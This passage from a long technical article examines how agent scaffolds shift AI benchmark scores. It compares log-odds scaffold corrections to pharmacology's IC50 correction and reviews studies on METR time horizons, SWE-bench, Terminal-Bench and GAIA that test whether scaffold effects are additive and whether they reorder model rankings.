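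A high Ki means weak binding, so a weaker binder corresponds to a more capable model. The probe stays bound even at a high concentration of a weak compound, just as a capable model still succeeds on difficult tasks. More probe raises the IC50 and a better scaffold raises the score, so in both cases the raw result overstates the quantity being estimated. Tracking the displaced probe instead would reverse these relationships, so that a tight binder would correspond to a capable model and extra probe to an unhelpful scaffold. The correction would stay the same.

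### Time horizons as 50% points

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already publishes a benchmark result that resembles an IC50. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes.

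METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its software tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model several times on every task and marks each run as a success or a failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, fits this curve to the results:

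log-odds of success = slope × (ln horizon − ln human time)

The fit finds the horizon and slope for which the curve best predicts the successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. When human time equals the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

With a slope of 1, this equation has exactly the shape of a one-site competition curve. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, just as a compound leaves 67% of the binding at half its IC50 and 80% at a quarter of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1. No law like mass action fixes the slope for AI models, so its closeness to 1 is a coincidence.

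METR originally gave each model its own slope, which can lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR (2026) replaced Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes in the data, the fitted curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the same analysis, a single slope shared by all the models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A shared slope makes the models' curves parallel, like those of competitive compounds.

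The 50% point also means something slightly different in the two fields. At the IC50, every receptor of one type has the same reduced chance of holding the probe, but a model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that take people the same amount of time. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

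Human time takes the place of the compound's concentration, because METR can assign it before any model attempts the task, but it is a much rougher measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Concentration has no such flat stretch, because doubling [I] always lowers the log-odds of one-site binding by 0.69.

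METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to assume difficulty keeps rising linearly on longer tasks.

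A time horizon resembles an IC50 in another way, because it includes the effect of the scaffold. If additivity holds and the slope is shared, then

horizon in scaffold S = horizon in scaffold R × e^(shift/slope)

With a slope of 1, a shift of 0.49 would raise a two-hour horizon to about three and a quarter hours. METR does not correct for this. It tries each model on a small set of development tasks and chooses a suitable scaffold, so two published horizons can include different scaffold effects. These effects may be small. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5, and neither product appeared to do better than METR's scaffolds.

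### Estimating and removing the shift

Suppose many models have scores in scaffold R, which serves as the reference scaffold, but a new model has a score only in scaffold S. If at least one older model has run in both on the same benchmark, its two scores give an estimate of the shift, which the evaluator subtracts from the new model's log-odds:

new model in R = new model in S − (reference model in S − reference model in R)

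Suppose the reference model scores 50% in R and 62% in S. Its log-odds are 0 and 0.49, so the shift is 0.49. The new model scores 70% in S, which is 0.85 in log-odds. Subtracting the shift leaves 0.36, so its estimated score in R is about 59%.

The evaluator can also do this calculation by division. The reference model's odds are 1.63 times higher in S than in R, so the evaluator divides the new model's odds of 2.33 by 1.63 and gets odds of 1.43, which is again a probability of 59%. This corresponds to dividing an IC50 by 1 + [L]/Kd.

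Near the middle of the scale the logarithms hardly matter, and subtracting 12 points from 70% would have given 58%. They matter more towards the ends. For a new model that scores 95% in S, the log-odds method gives 92% in R and plain subtraction gives 83%. For one that scores 10%, the log-odds method gives 6% and plain subtraction gives −2%, which is impossible.

Chance adds a fair amount of uncertainty even if additivity holds exactly. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, if we treat every result as an independent draw, the 95% range around the 59% estimate is about 51% to 66%. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because all the runs use the same tasks. Averaging the shifts of ten similar reference models would narrow the range to about 54% to 64%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the new model's own score.

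Testing the method also requires a second reference model, because any two scores for a single model produce a shift and so can't contradict the equation. If the second model scores 30% in R, a shift of 0.49 predicts that it will score 41% in S. A score of 30% in S would suggest that the scaffold does not help all models equally.

### Average scores and individual tasks

The Rasch model describes success on one task at a time, while the estimator above uses a model's average score over a whole benchmark. The two agree exactly only if every task is equally difficult.

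Suppose half the tasks on a benchmark have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2, and a scaffold S adds exactly 1 to every model's log-odds on every task. A reference model with an ability of 0 scores 50% in R and 61% in S, so the log-odds of its average score rise by only 0.45. For a stronger model with an ability of 2, the average score rises from 74% in R to 86% in S, a shift of 0.78. Using the reference model's shift of 0.45 to correct the stronger model's 86% gives 80%, which is 6 points above its actual score in R, even though S adds the same amount to the log-odds on every task.

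This happens because a scaffold can't change the outcome on tasks that a model almost always solves or almost always fails. Averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty flattens the curve, as two kinds of binding site flatten a competition curve. Flattening by a constant factor would do no harm, because it would shrink the reference model's shift and the new model's shift by the same proportion. If difficulties follow a broad bell curve and scores are not extreme, the factor is nearly constant and the simple estimator works well. The estimator works less well when there are clusters of very easy or very hard tasks.

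A task-by-task fit avoids the problem by estimating each task's difficulty from many runs. Truong and Koyejo prove that, under the Rasch model, the total number of successes on a given set of tasks contains all the information about ability. Two models with the same total on the same tasks therefore get the same estimate, whichever tasks they solved. Besides the total, the fit needs only the tasks' difficulties. The total is not enough if some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do, because successes on those tasks should then count for more.

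### A shift without a theory and a scale without a zero

In pharmacology, a laboratory can calculate the shift, 1 + [L]/Kd, before it adds any test compound. The main difference for benchmarks is that no comparable formula predicts a scaffold's effect from its tools, prompts or token budget. An evaluator has to estimate the shift from other models' scores, and the estimate is accurate only to the extent that the new model responds to the scaffold as they did.

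The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every model's ability and every task's difficulty changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It fixes the zero by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark, to 0. The unit is arbitrary too, so the paper also sets WinoGrande's slope to 1. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 means little alone, but it implies a score of about 93% on WinoGrande, compared with about 83% for GPT-4, whose capability is 1.60.

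Adding a scaffold term leaves a second constant undetermined. An evaluator could add 5 to every model term and subtract 5 from every scaffold term without changing any prediction. Expressing difficulty in human time gives tasks an outside scale, but it does not show how much of a run's success is due to the model and how much to the scaffold.

Pharmacology has an external reference point, because Ki refers to a well with no probe. The nearest equivalent would be a model with no scaffold, but a model that cannot open files or run code cannot attempt most programming benchmarks. Even the wording of a plain question is a form of elicitation. Evaluators therefore have to choose one scaffold and set its effect to zero. A corrected score is then the model's ability relative to that scaffold. If additivity holds, choosing a different scaffold shifts every model's corrected score by the same amount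 and leaves the differences between models unchanged.

Fixing a zero does not separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds unless enough models have been run in more than one scaffold. If a scaffold has run only one model, and that model has run in no other scaffold, a strong model in a weak scaffold looks the same as a weak model in a strong one. In the SWE-bench Verified data that Bulut analysed, 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold.

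### What plays the part of the probe?

The scaffold effect takes the place of the probe's term in the equation. Like the probe, a scaffold is present throughout the measurement, the evaluator chooses it, and it can be the same for every model in a comparison. Programmers can also save its code and rerun it years later. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, already serves as a fixed reference on SWE-bench Verified, where it accounts for 39 of Bulut's 166 runs. But evaluators cannot run a saturation experiment on a scaffold alone, because it solves nothing without a model.

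The other candidate is an anchor model, a well-studied model that evaluators run in every scaffold. Like the probe, it is a familiar reference, but it takes no part in the new model's run, whereas the probe competes with the test compound in the same well. It is more like a control compound that a chemist tests in every assay. If the control's IC50 is 30 nM in one assay and 100 nM in another, the second assay's correction factor is 3.3 times larger. A competitive compound with an IC50 of 60 nM in the first assay should then have an IC50 of 200 nM in the second, and the chemist can calculate this without knowing [L] or Kd.

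The estimator for benchmark scores follows this second procedure. The scaffold takes the place of the probe in the equation, and the anchor model provides the information that a laboratory would get from [L] and Kd, so evaluators need both a scaffold and an anchor model.

Using anchor models has the same weakness as using control compounds. A shift taken from a competitive control would put an error into the IC50 of a noncompetitive enzyme inhibitor, which needs no correction. Likewise, a shift taken from anchor models would put an error into the score of a new model that gains nothing from a scaffold. Anchor models can also become unavailable. When METR measured its first time horizons, the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so it had to use the closest substitutes.

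### Assumptions to test

The estimator gives a trustworthy answer only if several things are true of real models and benchmarks:

- A scaffold moves every model by about the same amount in log-odds, so the pair term is small. If it is large, changing the scaffold can reverse the order of two models.
- The reference models respond to the scaffold as the new model does, even when the new model is much abler or its developer trained it to work in one particular scaffold.
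- The shift is stable over the tasks and token budgets in question. A shift measured with a small budget may not hold with a large one.
- One number for each model and one for each task describe the results well enough. A model that is strong at coding and weak at research may have no single ability to estimate.
- Scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to carry information. At either limit the log-odds are infinite, and close to it a few tasks can change the estimate a great deal.
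- Some models have a capability that evaluators know from other evidence. Without them, evaluators can check whether corrected scores agree with each other but not whether they are right.

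## How accurately a scaffold correction predicts scores

The estimator relies most on the assumption of additivity. Two 2026 studies fitted the additive equation to public coding leaderboards, and it predicted unseen results well in both. However, much of that accuracy comes from estimates of model strength and task difficulty, neither of which requires a scaffold correction.

### Predicting new combinations

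Ge and colleagues combined four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a computer terminal) and GSO (making existing code run faster). On SWE-bench Pro and GSO, every model ran in the same scaffold, so only SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench can test the equation on new model-scaffold combinations. The team hid some combinations, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the hidden results task by task. The model and scaffold in each hidden combination appeared separately in the remaining data.

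Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The additive equation reached 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone, regardless of model or scaffold, gave 0.852 and 0.839. A fit that included the held-out results reached 0.949 and 0.935.

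So knowing the model and the scaffold helps, but these figures do not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. AUC is also a weak test of whether the two effects add. In another test on SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, and using only the larger of the two gave 0.937. A version that let good scaffolds help some models more than others also scored 0.939.

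A different check used Terminus 2, a fixed scaffold in which Terminal-Bench's creators ran many models. Ge and colleagues measured each model's ability from its Terminus 2 runs alone and found a correlation of 0.974 with the model term from a fit to all the runs. They caution that the average model had run in only about three scaffolds, Terminus 2 and two others, which may explain why splitting ability into two parts reduced the equation's accuracy so little. The fit to all the runs also included the Terminus 2 runs, so the two sets of abilities are partly based on the same results.

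When each model is tested with only a few scaffolds, an additive equation can match the scores closely even if model and scaffold effects don't add. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) fitted such an equation to 20 average scores from SWE-bench Verified and explained 98.9% of the variation. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, the equation had 16 parameters, so a close match to 20 scores was likely anyway.

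### How much belongs to the scaffold

The pair term allowed Bulut to test additivity directly. With it, the equation is

log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

The fit treats the model, scaffold and pair terms as draws from three bell curves and estimates the variance of each. Each term's share of the total variance is the share of the spread in ability between runs that it accounts for. Bulut used 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Most of the Terminal-Bench runs attempted each of the benchmark's 89 tasks five times. The Terminal-Bench data came from Ge and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

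Bulut fitted the equation to all the runs and again to a connected core. To find the core, he repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had run only one model, until no such runs remained.

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
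| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold's estimated 38% share of the variance across all SWE-bench runs is not trustworthy, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a run's ability is 1.00 above average and its model and scaffold appear in no other run, the fit can only divide that 1.00 in proportion to the estimated variances, giving about 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair. Because this division is calculated from the estimated shares, it provides no evidence for them.

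The connected core avoids this problem, but on SWE-bench it contains only ten models and ten scaffolds, and Bulut's 95% interval for the scaffold's share there is 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench estimate is more precise because 29 of the benchmark's 55 models ran in more than one scaffold. Its interval for the scaffold's share of all runs is 4% to 14%.

Bulut tested additivity by comparing the equation's fit with and without the pair term. If additivity held exactly, the test statistic would exceed 3.8 less than one time in twenty. It was 185 for the SWE-bench core and 181 for the Terminal-Bench core, so strict additivity fails on both benchmarks. Removing the scaffold term gave a statistic of 15.3 on Terminal-Bench but only 2.6 on SWE-bench, which is not significant. On SWE-bench, the evidence is therefore much stronger for pair effects, which a common correction cannot remove, than for a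 common scaffold effect.

The pair effects are still small compared with the differences between models. Their standard deviation is 0.54 in log-odds on all SWE-bench runs and 0.31 on Terminal-Bench, against 1.29 and 1.55 for models.

The pair term reflects how well a model suits a scaffold, but it also includes chance differences between runs and changes that the labels do not record, such as a new scaffold version or a different number of attempts. Liu and colleagues found five model-scaffold combinations that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified more than once. The best and worst submissions of the same combination typically differed by 27 of the 500 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points. Faulty records can have an even larger effect. Bulut dropped two runs whose result files contradicted their reported scores, and keeping them would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

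### What the scaffold term adds to a prediction

To remove the overlap, Bulut estimated the model terms without any Terminus 2 runs and repeated the Terminus 2 check. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both measurements.

This is a strong result, but correlations tend to be high when models differ widely in ability. A correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained. If the 25 models vary as much as Terminal-Bench's models in general, the typical error is about 0.48 in log-odds. For a task that a model solves half the time, that error would change the predicted success rate by 12 percentage points.

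The scaffold term improved predictions of actual scores on Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified. The baseline prediction for each run was the mean score of the same model's other runs. On 102 held-out Terminal-Bench runs, the equation was off by an average of 4.1 points and the baseline by 4.9, so knowing the scaffold removed about a sixth of the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation was off by an average of 7.4 points and the baseline by 7.2. This baseline is hard to beat because averaging a model's runs across several scaffolds already cancels some of the scaffold effects.

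The equation improves on the plain mean in one way, by giving a realistic estimate of its uncertainty. Its 95% intervals for ability contained the measured value for 94% of the new combinations on SWE-bench and 93% of the held-out runs on Terminal-Bench. When the exact combination had appeared before, only 58% of the intervals did, because the equation relied too heavily on the earlier run.

Running a few tasks can be more informative than a prediction. Ge and colleagues used the additive equation to predict the abilities of 30 hidden combinations on SWE-bench Verified, with an average error of 0.79 in log-odds. Testing a combination on about ten randomly chosen tasks was equally accurate. In Bulut's analysis, 25 tasks chosen to suit the estimated ability gave the full score with an average error of 3.2 points, provided the tasks' difficulties were already known.

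An evaluator who can run the new model in the reference scaffold should therefore test it there on a few dozen tasks instead of correcting its score from another scaffold. The correction is most useful when the evaluator cannot run the model in the reference scaffold, for example because the developer has withdrawn it.

### The error of a corrected score

The size of the pair term also determines how accurate the estimator from the previous section can be. When an evaluator uses the average shift of n reference models to convert a new model's score from scaffold S to the reference scaffold R, the model abilities and the common scaffold effects cancel, which leaves only pair terms:

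error = (new model's pair term in S − its pair term in R) − average over the reference models of (pair term in S − pair term in R)

Suppose all the pair terms are independent and have standard deviation s. The new model contributes two of them, with a combined variance of 2s². Each reference model also contributes 2s², and averaging over n models reduces this to 2s²/n. Before any sampling error,

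error variance = 2s² × (1 + 1/n)

Adding reference models shrinks only the second part. The standard deviation of the error cannot fall below 1.41s no matter how many are added, because the reference models provide no information about the new model's own pair terms.

To convert the error into percentage points, we need to know how much a score changes per unit of log-odds. For small changes on a task with a 50% success rate, this slope is 25 points per unit. It is lower on a whole benchmark because the tasks vary in difficulty. Bulut's typical standard error of 0.14 for an ability measured on 500 tasks implies a slope of about 10 points per unit on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the standard deviation of the error for each of the two pair standard deviations that Bulut estimated.

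| Pair SD (s) | Reference models (n) | Error in log-odds | Points on a task with 50% success | Points on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.62 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.31 | 10 | 0.46 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.31 | Unlimited | 0.44 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.54 | 1 | 1.08 | 25 | 11 |
| 0.54 | 10 | 0.80 | 19 | 8 |
| 0.54 | Unlimited | 0.76 | 18 | 8 |

With ten reference models and a pair standard deviation of 0.54, the 95% range around a corrected SWE-bench score is roughly 16 points either way. That is wider than the differences between most competing models. Liu and colleagues report that the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified span only 8.8 points.

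Correcting can still be much more accurate than using the score from S unchanged as the score in R. The uncorrected error contains the difference between the two scaffolds' common effects as well as the new model's pair terms, so its variance is twice the scaffold variance plus 2s². With Terminal-Bench's scaffold variance of 0.22 and pair standard deviation of 0.31, the uncorrected error has a standard deviation of about 0.80, and correcting with ten reference models lowers it to 0.46. The correction helps whenever the scaffold variance exceeds s²/n, but it can add more error than it removes when scaffolds differ little on average.

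Adding tasks would hardly make a corrected score more accurate. With 500 tasks, sampling error raises the 0.80 in the table only to about 0.82. In Bulut's simulated leaderboards, increasing the benchmark from 200 to 500 tasks also made little difference to predictions for new combinations. These missed by about 5 points when the pair standard deviation was 0.3 and by 14 to 15 points when it was 1.0.

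*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about ranking models. It measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high value means that a ranking would probably hold if the tasks and scaffolds changed. With the few scaffolds that current leaderboards cover, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097.

The formula also assumes that the new model's pair terms are unrelated to those of the reference models and no larger. A developer that trains a model for one scaffold could break this assumption. Ge and colleagues warn that their additive equation may stop working as this practice spreads.

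### Tests on complete grids

Leaderboards lack scores for many combinations of model and scaffold, but some recent studies ran every model in every scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the average score for every combination of ten models and seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. These scores can be used to test the estimator directly, which the paper does not do. The test treats each model in turn as new, uses a correction based on the other models to predict its score in one scaffold from its score in another, and compares the prediction with the real score.

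One model, Qwen3.8-27B, behaves very differently from the other nine. Nearly all the scores for those nine lie between 57% and 73%, so percentage points are an adequate unit for measuring error. Across all pairs of scaffolds, the corrected scores have a root-mean-square error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the uncorrected scores.

Most of this small gain comes from one scaffold, Nanobot, with which six of the nine models get their lowest score. Without Nanobot, the uncorrected error is 2.7 points and the corrected error is 2.9. The other six scaffolds have such similar average effects that the correction mostly adds the reference models' pair terms to the error.

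*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has a similar pattern in its grid of three models and three scaffolds. The scaffold accounts for 0.29% of the variance in whether a run solves a task, and the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for 0.36%. Applying the same correction to all models could therefore remove less than half of the variation from changing the scaffold.

Those two grids have only one counted run of each task per combination of model and scaffold, so chance variation between runs inflates the apparent interaction. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in five scaffolds three times each on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Even after averaging three runs, run-to-run variation of this size would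 be expected to produce an apparent interaction of about 6% if every scaffold affected all models equally, so only about half of the 12% is likely to be real.

Repeated runs can therefore reduce the error of a corrected score, but not the part caused by a real mismatch between a model and a scaffold. In the grid of Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9% in the scaffold Goose and 61.7% in Claude Code. The other nine models averaged almost the same in both, so a correction based on them would estimate Qwen's Claude Code score at about 26%, which is 36 points too low. The error formula, using the pair terms of those nine models, gives a standard deviation of only 2.9 points, so its error range would not have included a miss of 36 points, which is about 12 standard deviations.

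## Whether changing the scaffold changes the order of models

Subtracting the same amount from every model's log-odds cannot change the order of models that ran in one scaffold. So if model A scores higher than model B in scaffold S but lower in scaffold R, no correction of this kind can turn the scores from S into the scores from R.

A reversal in the order of models is also stronger evidence against a common shift than unequal gains are. Gains that are equal in log-odds can be unequal in percentage points, but no change of scale that keeps higher scores higher can undo a reversal.

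The better scaffold can differ between models without changing the models' order. Suppose that moving from scaffold R to scaffold S raises model A's score from 50% to 60% and lowers model B's from 35% to 30%. A does better with S and B does better with R, which rules out a common shift, but A still beats B with both scaffolds. The order changes only if B gains on A by more than A's lead with R.

This reasoning assumes that one number describes each model's ability. Suppose model A has log-odds of success of 3 on half the tasks and −3 on the rest, for an average score of 50%, while model B has log-odds of −0.1 on every task and averages 47.5%. A scaffold that adds 1 to the log-odds on every task raises A to 55% and B to 71%. B now scores higher, even though the shift is the same for both models, because A finds every task either so easy or so hard that the shift barely changes its chance of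 success.

### Reversals on a public leaderboard

Liu and colleagues used the public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to check whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The range was 19.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet in eight scaffolds and 15.6 points for GPT-4o in six.

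The test for equal shifts used pairs of models that had both run in the same two scaffolds. It compared how many more tasks each model solved in one scaffold than in the other. These differences were significantly unequal in six of nine comparisons, after adjustment for the number of tests. For example, an agent from the software company EPAM solved 95 more tasks than a scaffold called SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more when both used Claude 4 Sonnet.

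Some pairs of scaffolds changed order when the model changed. EPAM's agent beat Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, a shift in the margin of 75.5 tasks, or 15.1 points. EPAM's agent and AutoCodeRover also reversed order, with a shift of 83 tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed scaffold correction "cannot recover a model ranking from these submissions".

The sign changes show that no fixed correction is exact. They are weaker evidence about the ranking of models, because they are changes in the order of the scaffolds, not the order of the models. If one model is far enough ahead of the other, it can stay ahead in both scaffolds, and an inexact correction would still rank the two correctly.

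A log-odds correction would remove some, but not all, of the change in EPAM's lead over SWE-agent between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's agent solved 263 tasks (an average of three submissions) and SWE-agent solved 168, a difference of 95 tasks, or 0.79 in log-odds. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the difference was 51 tasks. That would be 0.54 in log-odds if EPAM's agent had matched the leaderboard's top score of 396, and less at a more typical score. EPAM's lead therefore shrinks by 46% in tasks and by at least 30% in log-odds.

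Changes that the labels do not record are a bigger problem. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, although the leaderboard data list the same model and scaffold for all three. If we use only the lowest of the three, the 75.5-task swing against Agentless falls to about 10 tasks. The significance tests do not account for this variation between submissions, because they resample the benchmark's tasks and treat each submission's results as fixed.

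The submissions are also self-selected. Teams choose which model to put in their scaffold and may spend months tuning the two together, so a difference between scaffolds can reflect engineering effort or access to a model. Only 61 of the 134 submissions had a usable model label. The additive fit used 16 parameters for 20 scores, so only four independent comparisons could show a failure of additivity. If the nine tests use those same scores, they overlap heavily.

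### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Starace avoided self-selection by running five models in three scaffolds himself. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. He used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each.

The ReAct scaffold is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has the model plan the work, do it and then judge the answer. The planner-executor scaffold has the model write a full plan before it gets any tools. The table leaves out runs spoiled by a bug that affected only Anthropic's models.

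| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 2 | Planner-executor, Level 2 | Largest gap, Level 2 | Largest gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 points | 25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 6 points |
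| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 4 points |

Each scaffold has a different winner at Level 2: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in planner-actor-rater and Gemini in planner-executor. Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku always fifth. Opus wins only if the spoiled runs are left out. If they count as failures, Opus is third in every scaffold, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini change places. GPT-5.5 then leads Gemini by 7 points in ReAct and trails it by 4 in planner-executor, but their 95% ranges overlap in both scaffolds, so chance could explain either lead.

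The evidence that changing the scaffold affects some models more than others is much stronger than the evidence that it reverses the order of any particular pair. Starace fitted a log-odds equation with and without a separate scaffold effect for each model. If all models shared the same scaffold effects, the test statistic would exceed 15.5 only one time in twenty. It was 122 without the spoiled runs and 83 with them.

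These scores also show how badly a correction can fail. Suppose an evaluator knows only Opus's 82% in planner-executor and wants to estimate its score in ReAct. Subtracting the average log-odds shift of the other four models gives 75%, but the real score is 56%, so the correction removes less than a third of the error. With Haiku as the only reference model, the estimate would be 87%, because Haiku scores lower in planner-executor than in ReAct.

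Before collecting data, Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held at Level 1, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. The prediction failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of any model. One possible reason is that Opus was already near its limit on the easier questions, while the harder ones left more room for a poor scaffold to lower its score.

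In their larger grid, Yao and colleagues found a pattern closer to his prediction. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B. Together, the two studies give no reliable rule for predicting a new model's sensitivity to the scaffold from its ability.

Starace's experiment has several flaws. The ReAct scaffold had a full web browser instead of the search tool in the other two, and it lacked their text editor, so its results mix the effects of the loop and the tools. He ran every model with its reasoning mode off, though people normally use it for hard tasks. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and all the missing runs were of Anthropic's models. A defect spoiled these runs when a model tried to fetch a web page. Leaving them out may inflate those models' scores, because questions that need many pages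 are probably harder than average.

The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so differences in tools don't affect a comparison between them. Moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-executor raised Gemini's Level 2 score by 11 points (95% range 4 to 19) and lowered Haiku's by 26 (17 to 36). Haiku's score still falls by 20 points if its spoiled runs count as failures. This is the study's best evidence that changing the scaffold doesn't shift every model's score by the same amount.

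Smaller experiments report larger reorderings, but chance could explain much of them. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and finished last in a third. The experiment used only 15 tasks, so each was worth nearly 7 points. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. One Qwen model ranked first in a scaffold that added a reviewer, with 93.6% of cases correct, and last in one where it had to search for the rules, with 82.1%. The overall test of whether scaffold effects differed between models was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

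### Ranking systems and ranking models

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, measures how much a ranking would change under different test conditions, such as different questions or examiners in education. The method splits the variation in scores into parts due to the people, the conditions and the combinations of the two. The researcher then decides which parts are signal and which are noise, based on what the ranking is for.

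Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the signal's share of the total: signal / (signal + noise).

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 22 benchmarks, with detailed results for nine from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their formula for the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + P/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance in ability between models, T is the variance from models doing well on different tasks, P is the variance of the pair terms, and E is the remaining variation in single results. The benchmark has t tasks, and each model runs in s scaffolds. The scaffold's average effect does not appear because it shifts all the models' scores equally.

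Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × s) but leaves P/s unchanged. With unlimited tasks, the reliability therefore reaches a ceiling:

highest possible reliability = M / (M + P/s)

Someone choosing a product needs a ranking of systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold. The buyer benefits if a model works unusually well in its scaffold, so the pair term and the scaffold's average effect both count as signal. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of systems, compared with between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

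Adding tasks would barely improve the reliability of the model ranking on some of these benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise it from 0.148 to 0.153. The best case was CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its reliability would rise from 0.84 to 0.89.

However, several of the low figures partly reflect missing data. The small version of SWE-bench Verified in this dataset has 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 combinations, so just two models ran in both. On USACO, a set of programming competition problems, only one did. With so little overlap, the estimated pair variance depends heavily on the statistical model's prior assumptions. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the order of models would match between two scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.15, with a 95%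 range from 0.004 to 0.58, so the orders could match hardly at all or a fair amount.

### Why small pair terms can still reorder models

Bulut estimated that pair terms account for only 4% to 9% of the variance in ability between runs, which seems inconsistent with such unreliable model rankings. The two analyses disagree much less when they use the same formula. The table applies the ceiling formula, with one scaffold, to the variances from each. For the nine benchmarks, we combined the general and benchmark-specific terms from Hardy and colleagues' joint fit, so that the figures describe models compared on a single benchmark.

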